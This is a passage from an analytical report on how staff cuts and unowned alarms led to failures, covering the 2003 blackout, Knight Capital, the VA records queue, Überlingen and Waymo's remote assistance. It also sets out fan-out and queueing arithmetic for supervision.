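Brabazon and Conlin had described this problem four years before the explosion. Besides the habit of taking crew size as given, they suggested that smaller crews were too recent to appear in many accident reports, and that it is hard to attribute an accident to the number of people present. They thought all these explanations probably applied. Smaller crews are no longer new, but their role in an accident is still hard to prove. Investigators can test a failed switch in a workshop, as the Board's did, but they have no such test for whether another operator would have prevented the accident.

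A low count of accidents attributed to staffing is therefore weak evidence that small crews are safe. A manager who searches the records before making a cut will find few warnings, and might find just as few if small crews were dangerous. Brabazon and Conlin point out that companies also lose the chance to learn from one another's cuts. Accident files leave out the cuts that did no harm, so they cannot show how often a cut leads to an accident.

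It is also possible to blame short staffing too readily, since any crew could have been bigger and after an accident someone will usually remember having asked for more people. The case against BP is stronger because its own reviewers had specified two board operators for start-ups years before the accident. When a crew requirement was written down beforehand, investigators can compare it with the crew on duty instead of relying on hindsight.

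Researchers can test the effect of crew size in experiments by changing the number of operators and keeping the fault the same. Brabazon and Conlin review such experiments from a Finnish nuclear power station and a Norwegian simulator laboratory. Larger crews appeared more effective with conventional displays, where operators had to combine separate readings themselves. An extra person seemed to add little with advanced displays that combined the readings for them. At Texas City, the flow readings were on separate screens and the operator had to combine them, which is some reason to think that a second operator would have been useful there.

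### Weather offices without overnight cover

The United States cut the staff of its public weather agencies in 2025. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people left the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) through dismissals and buyouts. They included dozens of senior meteorologists at the National Weather Service, the part of NOAA that issues forecasts. The service lost about 15% of its staff, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026).

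The computer models behind the forecasts kept running, but they depend on measurements, including those from weather balloons that staff launch. *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025) reports that the agency had reduced launches by March 2025 because it was short of staff. Cover at the forecasting offices also fell, and the weather service's leaders told the Department of Commerce that some offices lacked 24-hour cover in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the cuts to taking bolts out of a steel building without knowing how many can go before it weakens.

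One evening in April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, and one tore through buildings in Ottawa, Kansas. That afternoon's forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Several weather balloon launches in the region had been late or had not happened that morning. Dineen writes that staff shortages may have caused these problems, which could have contributed to the error, but that it is difficult to establish exactly why such a forecast fails. In response to the wider criticism, a spokesperson for the weather service said that "NOAA's weather model performance shows no evidence of degradation".

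The reply and the criticism can both be correct, because the spokesperson was talking about the models and the critics were worried about the people who supply the models with data and keep watch overnight. One bad afternoon in Kansas would barely change a model's average accuracy over many days and places, and that average does not measure whether anyone is on duty at 3 a.m. The critics have a plausible chain of events but no proof that a full staff would have forecast the tornadoes.

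The government has since reversed some of the cuts. CBS News reported in *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* that offices nationwide had been ordered to resume launching balloons every 12 hours. Harvey (2026) reported in *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* that in June 2026 the service was still reorganising and hiring for hundreds of posts that the cuts had left empty. Many of the recruits are entry-level, so the service may restore its staff numbers well before it replaces the experience of the senior meteorologists who left.

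## Alarms that reach no one who can act

An alarm can go unanswered even when many staff are present. The signal may not reach anyone, or the person who receives it may lack the time or means to act. Investigators have traced such failures in an electricity control room, a trading firm, a hospital and an air traffic control centre. In one case a rostered post was empty, and in others nobody had ever been assigned to handle the alarms.

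### Alarm software that stopped silently

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, ran its part of the grid from a control room where computers compared readings with set limits. The computers sounded an alarm when a switch opened or a line carried too much power. There were too many readings for people to watch, so the operators relied on the alarms and took silence to mean that nothing important had changed.

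Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New readings piled up until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. The rest of the system still collected accurate readings and the operators could still control the grid, so they saw little sign of a problem.

| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nothing seems wrong |
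| 14:27 | A high-voltage line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of the event |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails and a standby takes over | The computer staff get an automatic page and do not tell the operators |
| 14:54 | The standby fails too | The computer staff get another page and again do not tell the operators |
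| 15:05 | A tree contact disconnects the first of three major lines | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Nobody asks the operators whether alarms are arriving |
| 15:32 | The second line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | The two groups now share the problem |
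| 16:06 | Another line fails and the blackout starts to spread | |

The three power lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched overgrown trees. By 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the wider blackout, and it may already have been too late. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

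FirstEnergy had planned its backup for a broken computer, but the fault was in a program. The standby server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages went to the computer staff, on the assumption that they would tell the operators. After the restart, the staff saw that every program was running and believed they had fixed the problem. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn the operators that the alarms had stopped.

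The neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and two regional grid bodies all phoned the operators to report trouble. The operators discounted these reports because they conflicted with their own out-of-date picture of the grid. For over an hour, nobody in the control room noticed that the alarm system was not working properly, a problem Bainbridge had anticipated in asking who would notice such a failure.

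One of those regional bodies, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to provide a second check. Around midday its grid-analysis program produced a bad result, and an analyst turned off the setting that ran it every five minutes so he could find out why. He fixed the fault but forgot to turn the setting back on before going to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but missing data about another line then kept the program from working properly for most of the next hour. FirstEnergy and MISO both lost their warnings that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

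If the operators had known immediately that their alarms had failed, they would have had about 50 minutes to start checking screens by hand before the first major line failed. That might not have been enough, because with both servers down a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three, and FirstEnergy did not routinely calculate whether its grid could survive the loss of another line. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability council, refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is fair, since somebody could have decided years earlier to monitor the alarm program.

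### Messages that nobody had to read

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

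The SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a group of Knight's staff received 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012. Some early orders had set off the emails from about 8:01, and the emails named the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

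When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and it had never retested the old function. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk also depended entirely on someone watching it. It sounded no alarm when the firm's holdings grew too large, and it did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running the old function too. Knight had no written guidance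 on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by making the emails part of its monitoring. That seems likely, though whoever read them would have needed to know that Power Peg should no longer exist, and the word "disabled" sounds harmless. Knight's staff might also have misdiagnosed the fault, as they did later that morning when they were giving it their full attention. But a wrong diagnosis at 8:30 would have cost much less, because Knight could have kept the router out of the market while it looked for the cause.

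A hospital in Spokane, Washington, had a similar problem with orders for medical care. In October 2020 it became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to use a new records system made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. A doctor ordering a scan or an appointment had to choose a location from a menu, but some of the locations were not linked to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the software showed the order as successful and sent it to a list called the "unknown queue". The hospital's staff did not know the list existed and could not open it.

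According to the VA Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a radiology technician reported missing orders four days after the system went live, because patients had been asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000.

VA reviewers later identified 149 cases of harm and classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue, and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was admitted to hospital.

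The software relied on doctors to pick a valid location and on somebody to deal with the exceptions. A Cerner manager told the inspectors that every customer had a queue for these exceptions, which "they monitor and work through". Nobody did this at Spokane, and a VA doctor complained of "unmanned queues". The VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the launch. VA's deputy secretary replied that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together. Cerner's records listed a VA manager as having approved its use, but that manager denied having heard of it.

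The deputy secretary also blamed human error for most unfulfilled orders. He objected to counting the radiology orders, about 77% of the total, saying they were not really unfulfilled. Radiology staff with the right access could find them in another part of the system, but the inspectors kept them in the count because staff still had to sort out each one. Leaving them out would still leave 2,512 unfulfilled orders for appointments and tests, and would not change the finding that patients had come to harm.

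Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but orders continued to reach the queue. On 23 June 2022 a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked that morning and found 522.

A queue with staff assigned to it can also fail if the message never arrives. EHRIntelligence's *OIG* reports that a patient in Columbus, Ohio, missed an appointment in 2022, and the new system did not send the missed appointment to the queue for rescheduling. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks after the appointment. According to the Inspector General's summary in VA OIG (2024), staff failed to make the required attempts to reschedule, and this "may have contributed" to the death.

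### One controller and a dead telephone

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the night shift had two controllers, but one usually went to rest in a lounge when traffic thinned out. Managers had tolerated this for years.

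The second controller left at about 21:15 (all times are UTC). The one who stayed had to control all of Zurich's airspace and cover some duties of the chief controller and the system manager, who had finished work at about 21:00. His only assistant was not qualified to control aircraft.

Technicians' work on the computer systems that night disabled a visual warning that would have appeared on the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians also switched off the main telephone system at 21:23, and the backup had a fault, which the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes to incorrect programming. The controller then had to guide a delayed airliner to Friedrichshafen airport, using a second screen and radio beside the first. He tried seven times to phone the airport on the faulty line.

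Meanwhile, the two jets were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. A neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe had a working warning system, which sounded at 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision. From 21:33:36, its controllers tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The main telephones came back at 21:34:37, and three of the calls then rang in Zurich unanswered. By then the Zurich controller was dealing with the two jets, and nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

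Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but its rules required it to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom it could not reach. The BFU thought the centre was right not to broadcast, because a warning would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49, 13 seconds after Karlsruhe's first call, to order one of the jets to descend and keep them at the prescribed distance. He gave the order at least a minute late. Answering that call immediately might still not have preserved the full distance, but it would probably have prevented the collision. The investigators believed that even the late order would have prevented it if the jets' onboard collision-avoidance systems had not reacted. Just after the controller told the passenger jet to descend, its onboard system told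 the crew to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo jet's crew obeyed their own system's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. The BFU lists the late order and the passenger jet crew's decision to follow it as immediate causes of the accident.

An audible warning also sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the room heard it, but the controller had already seen the danger.

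The people who planned the night assumed that a controller could manage without some of his equipment. The BFU agreed, provided that someone compensated for the missing equipment, for example by keeping a second controller at the screens. Management had placed a system manager and a technical expert in the control room, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller, and he took the expert for another technician. The rules also required someone to warn neighbouring centres when the telephones were out of service, but nobody was assigned the task and nobody did it.

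The BFU believed one controller could have handled the three aircraft safely, and the controller had thought so too. But he was also dealing with faulty equipment and did not know what help was available, and the colleague who might have noticed the two jets was out of earshot.

### Empty posts and jobs that never existed

Zurich is the clearest of the four cases of missing staff. The company had two controllers on the roster, and a manager could have seen that one was missing by walking into the room. There had also been a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close. Investigators attributed this partly to his misjudging the distance, and said the lack of a second controller had made it worse. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but on the night of the collision the technical work had disabled the scale,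 among other features.

No one at Knight or Spokane had ever been assigned to read the messages, so a review of staff cuts would not have found the problem. The time to check for it was when new software arrived. The VA's older records system did not let a doctor sign an invalid order, so the doctor had to correct it on the spot and no one needed to watch a queue. The new system created daily work that the hospital had not planned for anyone to do. FirstEnergy had people in both the control room and the computer department, but the warning did not get from one to the other.

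A company that checks only how many staff it has would therefore catch Zurich's problem but miss the other three. It also needs to check where every warning goes and who has to respond.

### Checking that someone has the alarm

The simplest protection against a silent failure is a regular test signal, often called a heartbeat. The system sends a harmless test alarm, for example every minute, along the same path as a real one. A separate device at the far end sounds its own alarm if three tests in a row fail to arrive. At FirstEnergy, this would have alerted the operators by about 14:20, roughly 45 minutes before the first major line failed. The test has to go through the alarm program itself, because a signal confirming only that the program was running would have missed the failure, as the checks after the restart did.

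To show that someone is paying attention, a system needs an acknowledgement, meaning that a person confirms having received the alarm. A heartbeat cannot show this. Knight's emails all arrived, but no one was paying attention to them. An acknowledgement is useful only if it comes from someone who can act. At Spokane, the doctor's screen showed success as soon as the software accepted the order. If it had shown "waiting" until the receiving clinic accepted the order, the doctor would have had a reason to follow up.

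Someone can also acknowledge an alarm and then fail to fix the problem. The Zurich controller gave an order, believed he had resolved the conflict and turned to the other screen. An alarm should therefore stay active until the danger has passed, even after someone acknowledges it.

If nobody acknowledges the alarm, escalation takes over, as it does with some ship bridge alarms. The delay has to leave the second person enough time:

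delay before escalation + second person's response time ≤ time available

In the earlier example, a tank overflows 15 minutes after its alarm, and responding takes 12 minutes. The system can therefore wait no more than three minutes for the first supervisor to answer. The table shows what happens if the first supervisor does not answer and the company has cut the second post.

| Who receives the alarm after three minutes | Their response | Outcome |
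| --- | --- | --- |
| A second supervisor on duty | 12 minutes | The flow stops just in time |
| Someone on call at home, 40 minutes away | At least 40 minutes | The tank overflows |
| The former supervisor's old number, which nobody has changed | None | The tank overflows |
| The first supervisor again, who has taken over the second job | Still none | The tank overflows |

In all four rows the software worked as designed, and a test that checks only whether it sent the second message would pass every time. If two supervisors each independently miss one alarm in ten, cutting the second post raises the share of unanswered alarms from one in a hundred to one in ten, even though the escalation list still has two entries.

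At Überlingen, the second controller was resting beyond calling distance, so the first would have had to phone him for help. By the time the first controller understood how serious the telephone problem was, it was too late. Automatic escalation might not have helped much either, because two minutes is very little time to wake someone, get him to a screen and let him work out the situation. When a danger develops that quickly, the second person needs to be in the room already.

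Every warning needs a named owner, preferably a post that someone fills whenever the warning could arrive. A group email address is a poor substitute, because everyone on the list can assume that somebody else is reading it. The company can keep a list of warnings and their owners, and check it before abolishing a post or installing new software. If a warning has no owner, the company should assign one or decide that the warning is not needed. The same list could cover routine notices, such as the one Zurich should have sent its neighbours about the telephones.

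### Too many alarms for one person

Alarms can also go unanswered because too many arrive at once, which engineers call an alarm flood. A common threshold, used in the international IEC standard, is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Over longer periods, the usual guidance is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, with two as the most a person can manage. These are rules of thumb, since one difficult alarm can take longer to handle than several easy ones.

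During the 2003 blackout, MISO's computers received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its staff missed them. Each signal identified only the switch, so someone had to look up which line it belonged to. Around 15:00, MISO's analysis also showed several hundred possible breaches of safe limits across its region, including some on FirstEnergy's grid.

Requiring people to acknowledge alarms works badly when many arrive at once, because they may press the button just to stop the noise. Escalation can make matters worse by sending the unanswered alarms to a second person who is already busy with the same emergency. Removing alarms that require no action and grouping those with a common cause works better.

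Because the threshold for an alarm flood is per operator, a staff cut can create a flood even if the equipment doesn't change. If a fault produces 16 alarms in ten minutes, two operators sharing them equally get eight each, while an operator working alone gets all 16.

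## How many systems one person can supervise

A manager needs to know in advance how many tanks, robots or vehicles one person can supervise. Robotics researchers estimate this with a formula called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich built it from two measurements in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

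fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. While it runs, the supervisor has time to help 27 ÷ 3 = 9 other robots, so one person can supervise 10 in all. The supervisor helps each robot once every 30 minutes and is never idle.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this as an upper limit. It applies to identical robots that work independently, so that trouble with one does not affect the others. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead divide the time a robot is actively working by the interaction time. This still gives 10 if the robot keeps working while it gets help, but 9 if it stops, because one of the ten is always standing still.

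Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A robot that stops at every obstacle needs more attention where there are more obstacles. Neglect time also depends on the standard the manager sets, since a manager who accepts worse performance can leave a robot alone for longer. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, though it may also get less done. If bad conditions cut the neglect time in the example from 27 minutes to 6, fan-out falls from 10 to 3. A supervisor who already has ten robots would still be responsible for all of them but able to manage only three.

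### Why ten is too many

Ten robots are manageable only if they need help strictly in turn and each takes exactly three minutes. In practice requests bunch together. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. In a simple single-server queue, requests arrive at random, one person handles them in order of arrival, and the length of each job varies randomly around an average. The average wait before help begins is then:

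mean wait = mean help time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If each system needs help twice an hour, for an average of 3 minutes each time, it takes up 6 minutes of every hour, or 10% of the supervisor's time.

| Systems | Utilisation | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 55% |
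| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Adding a ninth system increases the work by an eighth but more than doubles the wait. The tank overflows 15 minutes after its alarm, so a 15-minute wait leaves the supervisor no time to prevent it. With ten systems, the supervisor has just enough time on average, but can't save idle minutes from quiet periods for busy ones, so the backlog grows over the long run.

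Two supervisors with five systems each are idle half the time. Merging their jobs into one post removes all the slack, although a manager might reasonably see them as two half-jobs. If both supervisors stay and each takes the next request from a shared list of ten systems, the mean wait falls from 3 minutes to 1. At 87.5% utilisation, the level BP's assessors measured at Texas City in steady running, the single-server formula gives a mean wait of seven times the length of the average task, although an operator can postpone some routine tasks.

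The model assumes that the supervisor takes no breaks and works at the same speed all day, and that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also gives urgent requests no priority over trivial ones. It overstates the variation in help times, which lengthens the predicted waits. If every request took exactly three minutes, the waits for five, eight and nine systems would be half as long.

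It also assumes that a system waiting for help keeps generating new requests at the usual rate. That can be true of a chemical plant, which may produce more alarms while the operator is busy with the first. But a robot that stops and waits cannot make a second request until someone has answered the first, so new requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. If ten such robots each run for an average of 27 minutes between requests, the mean wait is about 6 minutes, and the backlog can never exceed ten.

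The robots lose working time while they wait for help. About a quarter of the ten are out of action at any moment, compared with a tenth if help were immediate. With 20 robots, the mean wait is 30 minutes and more than half of them are standing still. The supervisor is busy almost every minute, so the arrangement would look very successful if it were judged by requests answered per hour.

### Experiments with robot teams

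The direct way to measure fan-out is to give people larger and larger teams of robots until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood found this too time-consuming. If the limit might lie anywhere between about 4 and 12 robots, researchers need many trials at each team size, and a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person many more robots than anyone could use, counted how many were working at regular intervals, and averaged the counts.

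The robots were simulated, since real ones would have meant building 15, five at each of three levels of intelligence. They had to touch every target among obstacles as quickly as possible. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the calculated effort per robot should have been the same at every level. The formula accounted for much of what happened, but the effort varied more than it predicted. For example, smarter robots did some of the problem solving themselves, which saved the person time.

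In an earlier attempt, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time without a supervisor. They put a robot in a random place with a random goal and timed it until it got stuck or arrived. The results were much too high. Video recordings showed that people redirected robots before they reached a dead end. People also distrusted the robots' ability to sort out small problems, so they gave them shorter tasks. Buyers who estimate fan-out from a manufacturer's figure for how long its machine runs alone could overestimate it for the same reasons.

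Interaction time also includes more than giving commands, which Olsen and Wood found to be a minor part of it. The person has to survey the robots and choose one, remember or work out what it was doing, and find a solution. Surveying takes longer with more robots, and working out what a robot was doing takes longer when the robots' situations differ. A small increase in this time can overload someone. In the queueing example, nine systems produce 18 requests an hour, so if the average help time rises from 3 minutes to 3.5, the work comes to 63 minutes an hour.

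Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues also object that the standard formula ignores false alarms (*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, 2010). If each robot in the first example also produced one false alarm per half-hour cycle, and the supervisor needed a minute to dismiss it, each robot would take 4 of the supervisor's 30 minutes. The limit would drop from ten robots to seven, before allowing for bunching.

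Crandall and colleagues tested people with one robot at a time, which takes fewer resources. They gave people a second task and used it to measure how much attention the robot left free, first in simulation and then with real robots. Olsen and Goodrich describe an earlier experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. People completed many more sums when the robot did more of the driving itself. There were very few participants, but the difference was statistically significant.

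These experiments are better evidence about productivity than about safety. A simulated robot stuck behind a tree loses a little time, but the delay does no serious harm. Researchers have also tended to keep the robots' tasks independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) did in later work on supervising several robots. This helps isolate the effect of team size, but it leaves out cases where many machines meet the same problem at once.

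### When every system needs help at once

Suppose 200 machines request help at once, ten people can respond, and each request takes one minute. The helpers clear ten requests a minute, so the last machine waits about 20 minutes. If the same 200 requests had arrived evenly over an hour, the helpers would have been busy a third of the time and hardly any machine would have waited. The average number of requests per hour is the same in both cases. To clear the burst within two minutes, the company would need 100 people, and 90 of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

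Adding machines of the same kind makes such bursts larger. They run the same software and may share a telephone network, a power supply or a street, so whatever disrupts one is likely to disrupt the others. On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stalled together in Wuhan, China. Caixin Global (2026) described it as a coordinated system failure.

### The San Francisco blackout

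On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had caused a backlog, which led some cars to add to the congestion.

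Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account, which can be compared with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
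| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
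| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That averages nearly two stops for each car in the area, though some news reports gave the figure as the number of cars. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The company told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars by hand 62 times. It knew of two more cases where police, firefighters or paramedics had moved a car, while the city had records of at least four.

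The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency said it could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, and that its busy staff had probably recorded too few incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the 2 hours 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

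Outsiders cannot reconstruct the main queue because Waymo has not said how many requests arrived, how long each took or how many people were answering. The average load does not look overwhelming. If all 7,000 crossings happened between noon and the suspension at 5:55, there were about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had required a one-minute check, that would have kept about 20 people busy, and Waymo reported some 70 on duty two months later. Probably the peak load was much higher than the average, the requests took longer than a minute, or most of the staff were busy with other cars.

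The delays may also have compounded. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggested, as speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to a shortage of staff. If he is right, the simple queue model underestimates the delays that evening, because a stopped car would have caused other cars to need help while it waited for its own answer. Answering requests strictly in order would also have been a poor policy, because freeing one car at the front of a jam might have released several behind it.

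Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without a check. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so that managers can react sooner. On the day of the outage, managers took almost an hour from the surge to the suspension, and had known about dark signals for five hours before that.

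The example with 200 machines suggests that removing unnecessary requests handles a burst better than hiring does. But Waymo's change covers only dark traffic lights, and a flood or an earthquake would raise different questions. The change may also make the cars less safe, depending on how often a person's answer had prevented a mistake. Neither of Waymo's accounts includes that figure.

Critics thought the company should have planned for the surge. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated. SFMTA asked the state to require companies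 to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to test those plans in exercises.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication. Its representatives said it could raise the number of remote staff with demand and had improved staffing for major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added. Several city supervisors (members of San Francisco's legislature) were unconvinced. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, said Waymo needed a workforce it could expand greatly in an emergency. He also objected to its use of staff in the Philippines. Their distance adds little to waiting times, since Waymo puts the one-way delay in its connections to overseas staff at about a quarter of a second, while a queue can last minutes.

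On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, cars still stalled, and several ran out of battery in the gridlock. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them. More people answering requests would have done little for a car with a flat battery, so a company also has to consider how many recovery crews it has and whether they can reach the cars.

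### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public figure for remote staffing. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent. The fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so the number on the road per agent is lower. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to The Star. With the same number of agents, that would be about 57 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may well have hired more.

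These agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests and give advice, which the car's software can reject. According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. The two ratios are hard to compare because a safety operator probably has a different job from an agent who answers questions.

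Human Progress argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone. This reasoning is sound for ordinary days. Seventy people have 4,200 minutes of working time in an hour, or 1.4 minutes per vehicle. If the cars regularly needed more than that, requests for help would keep piling up.

The ratio gives much less information about an emergency. Suppose the 70 agents share one queue of independent one-minute requests and are busy 80% of the time. The average wait would be well under a second, compared with four minutes for a single supervisor who was equally busy. A large pool's day-to-day performance will therefore look excellent. But this pool's spare capacity is equal to only 14 agents, so if 200 extra requests arrived together, it would need about 14 minutes to work through them.

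Judging how close Waymo or its competitors are to that position requires knowing how often their cars request help and how long each request takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer. There are no federal standards for remote assistance. California has dealt with one of the two queues from the blackout with a state law that requires companies, from July 2026, to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

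The report from Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Hurrying agents to reduce waiting times might lead to more errors like this.

Even a full record of requests would miss cases where a car needed help but did not request it. Koopman told the newspaper that driverless cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble. In May 2026 a Waymo car carrying two passengers drove into a closed lane on a motorway near San Francisco, swerved through the traffic cones and sped past workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. One passenger said that he pressed the support button and that nobody answered until the car had left the motorway. Cars that fail to recognise trouble will also make few requests, so a low request rate does not by itself show that one person can safely supervise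 many cars.

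## Attention, fatigue and workload among the staff who remain

Supervisors have to watch for problems that an automated system does not report. Two people on duty share this work in ways that a roster does not show. One keeps watching while the other writes a note or answers the phone. Each may catch what the other has missed, and conversation helps both stay alert. When an alarm sounds, they can divide the tasks. If a cut leaves only one person on duty, that person has to stay alert through quiet hours without company and handle emergencies alone.

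*A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) reviews the few earlier studies of teams running complex processes. Teams controlled the process and diagnosed failures better than individuals did. But team members may keep quiet about an odd reading to avoid a disagreement.

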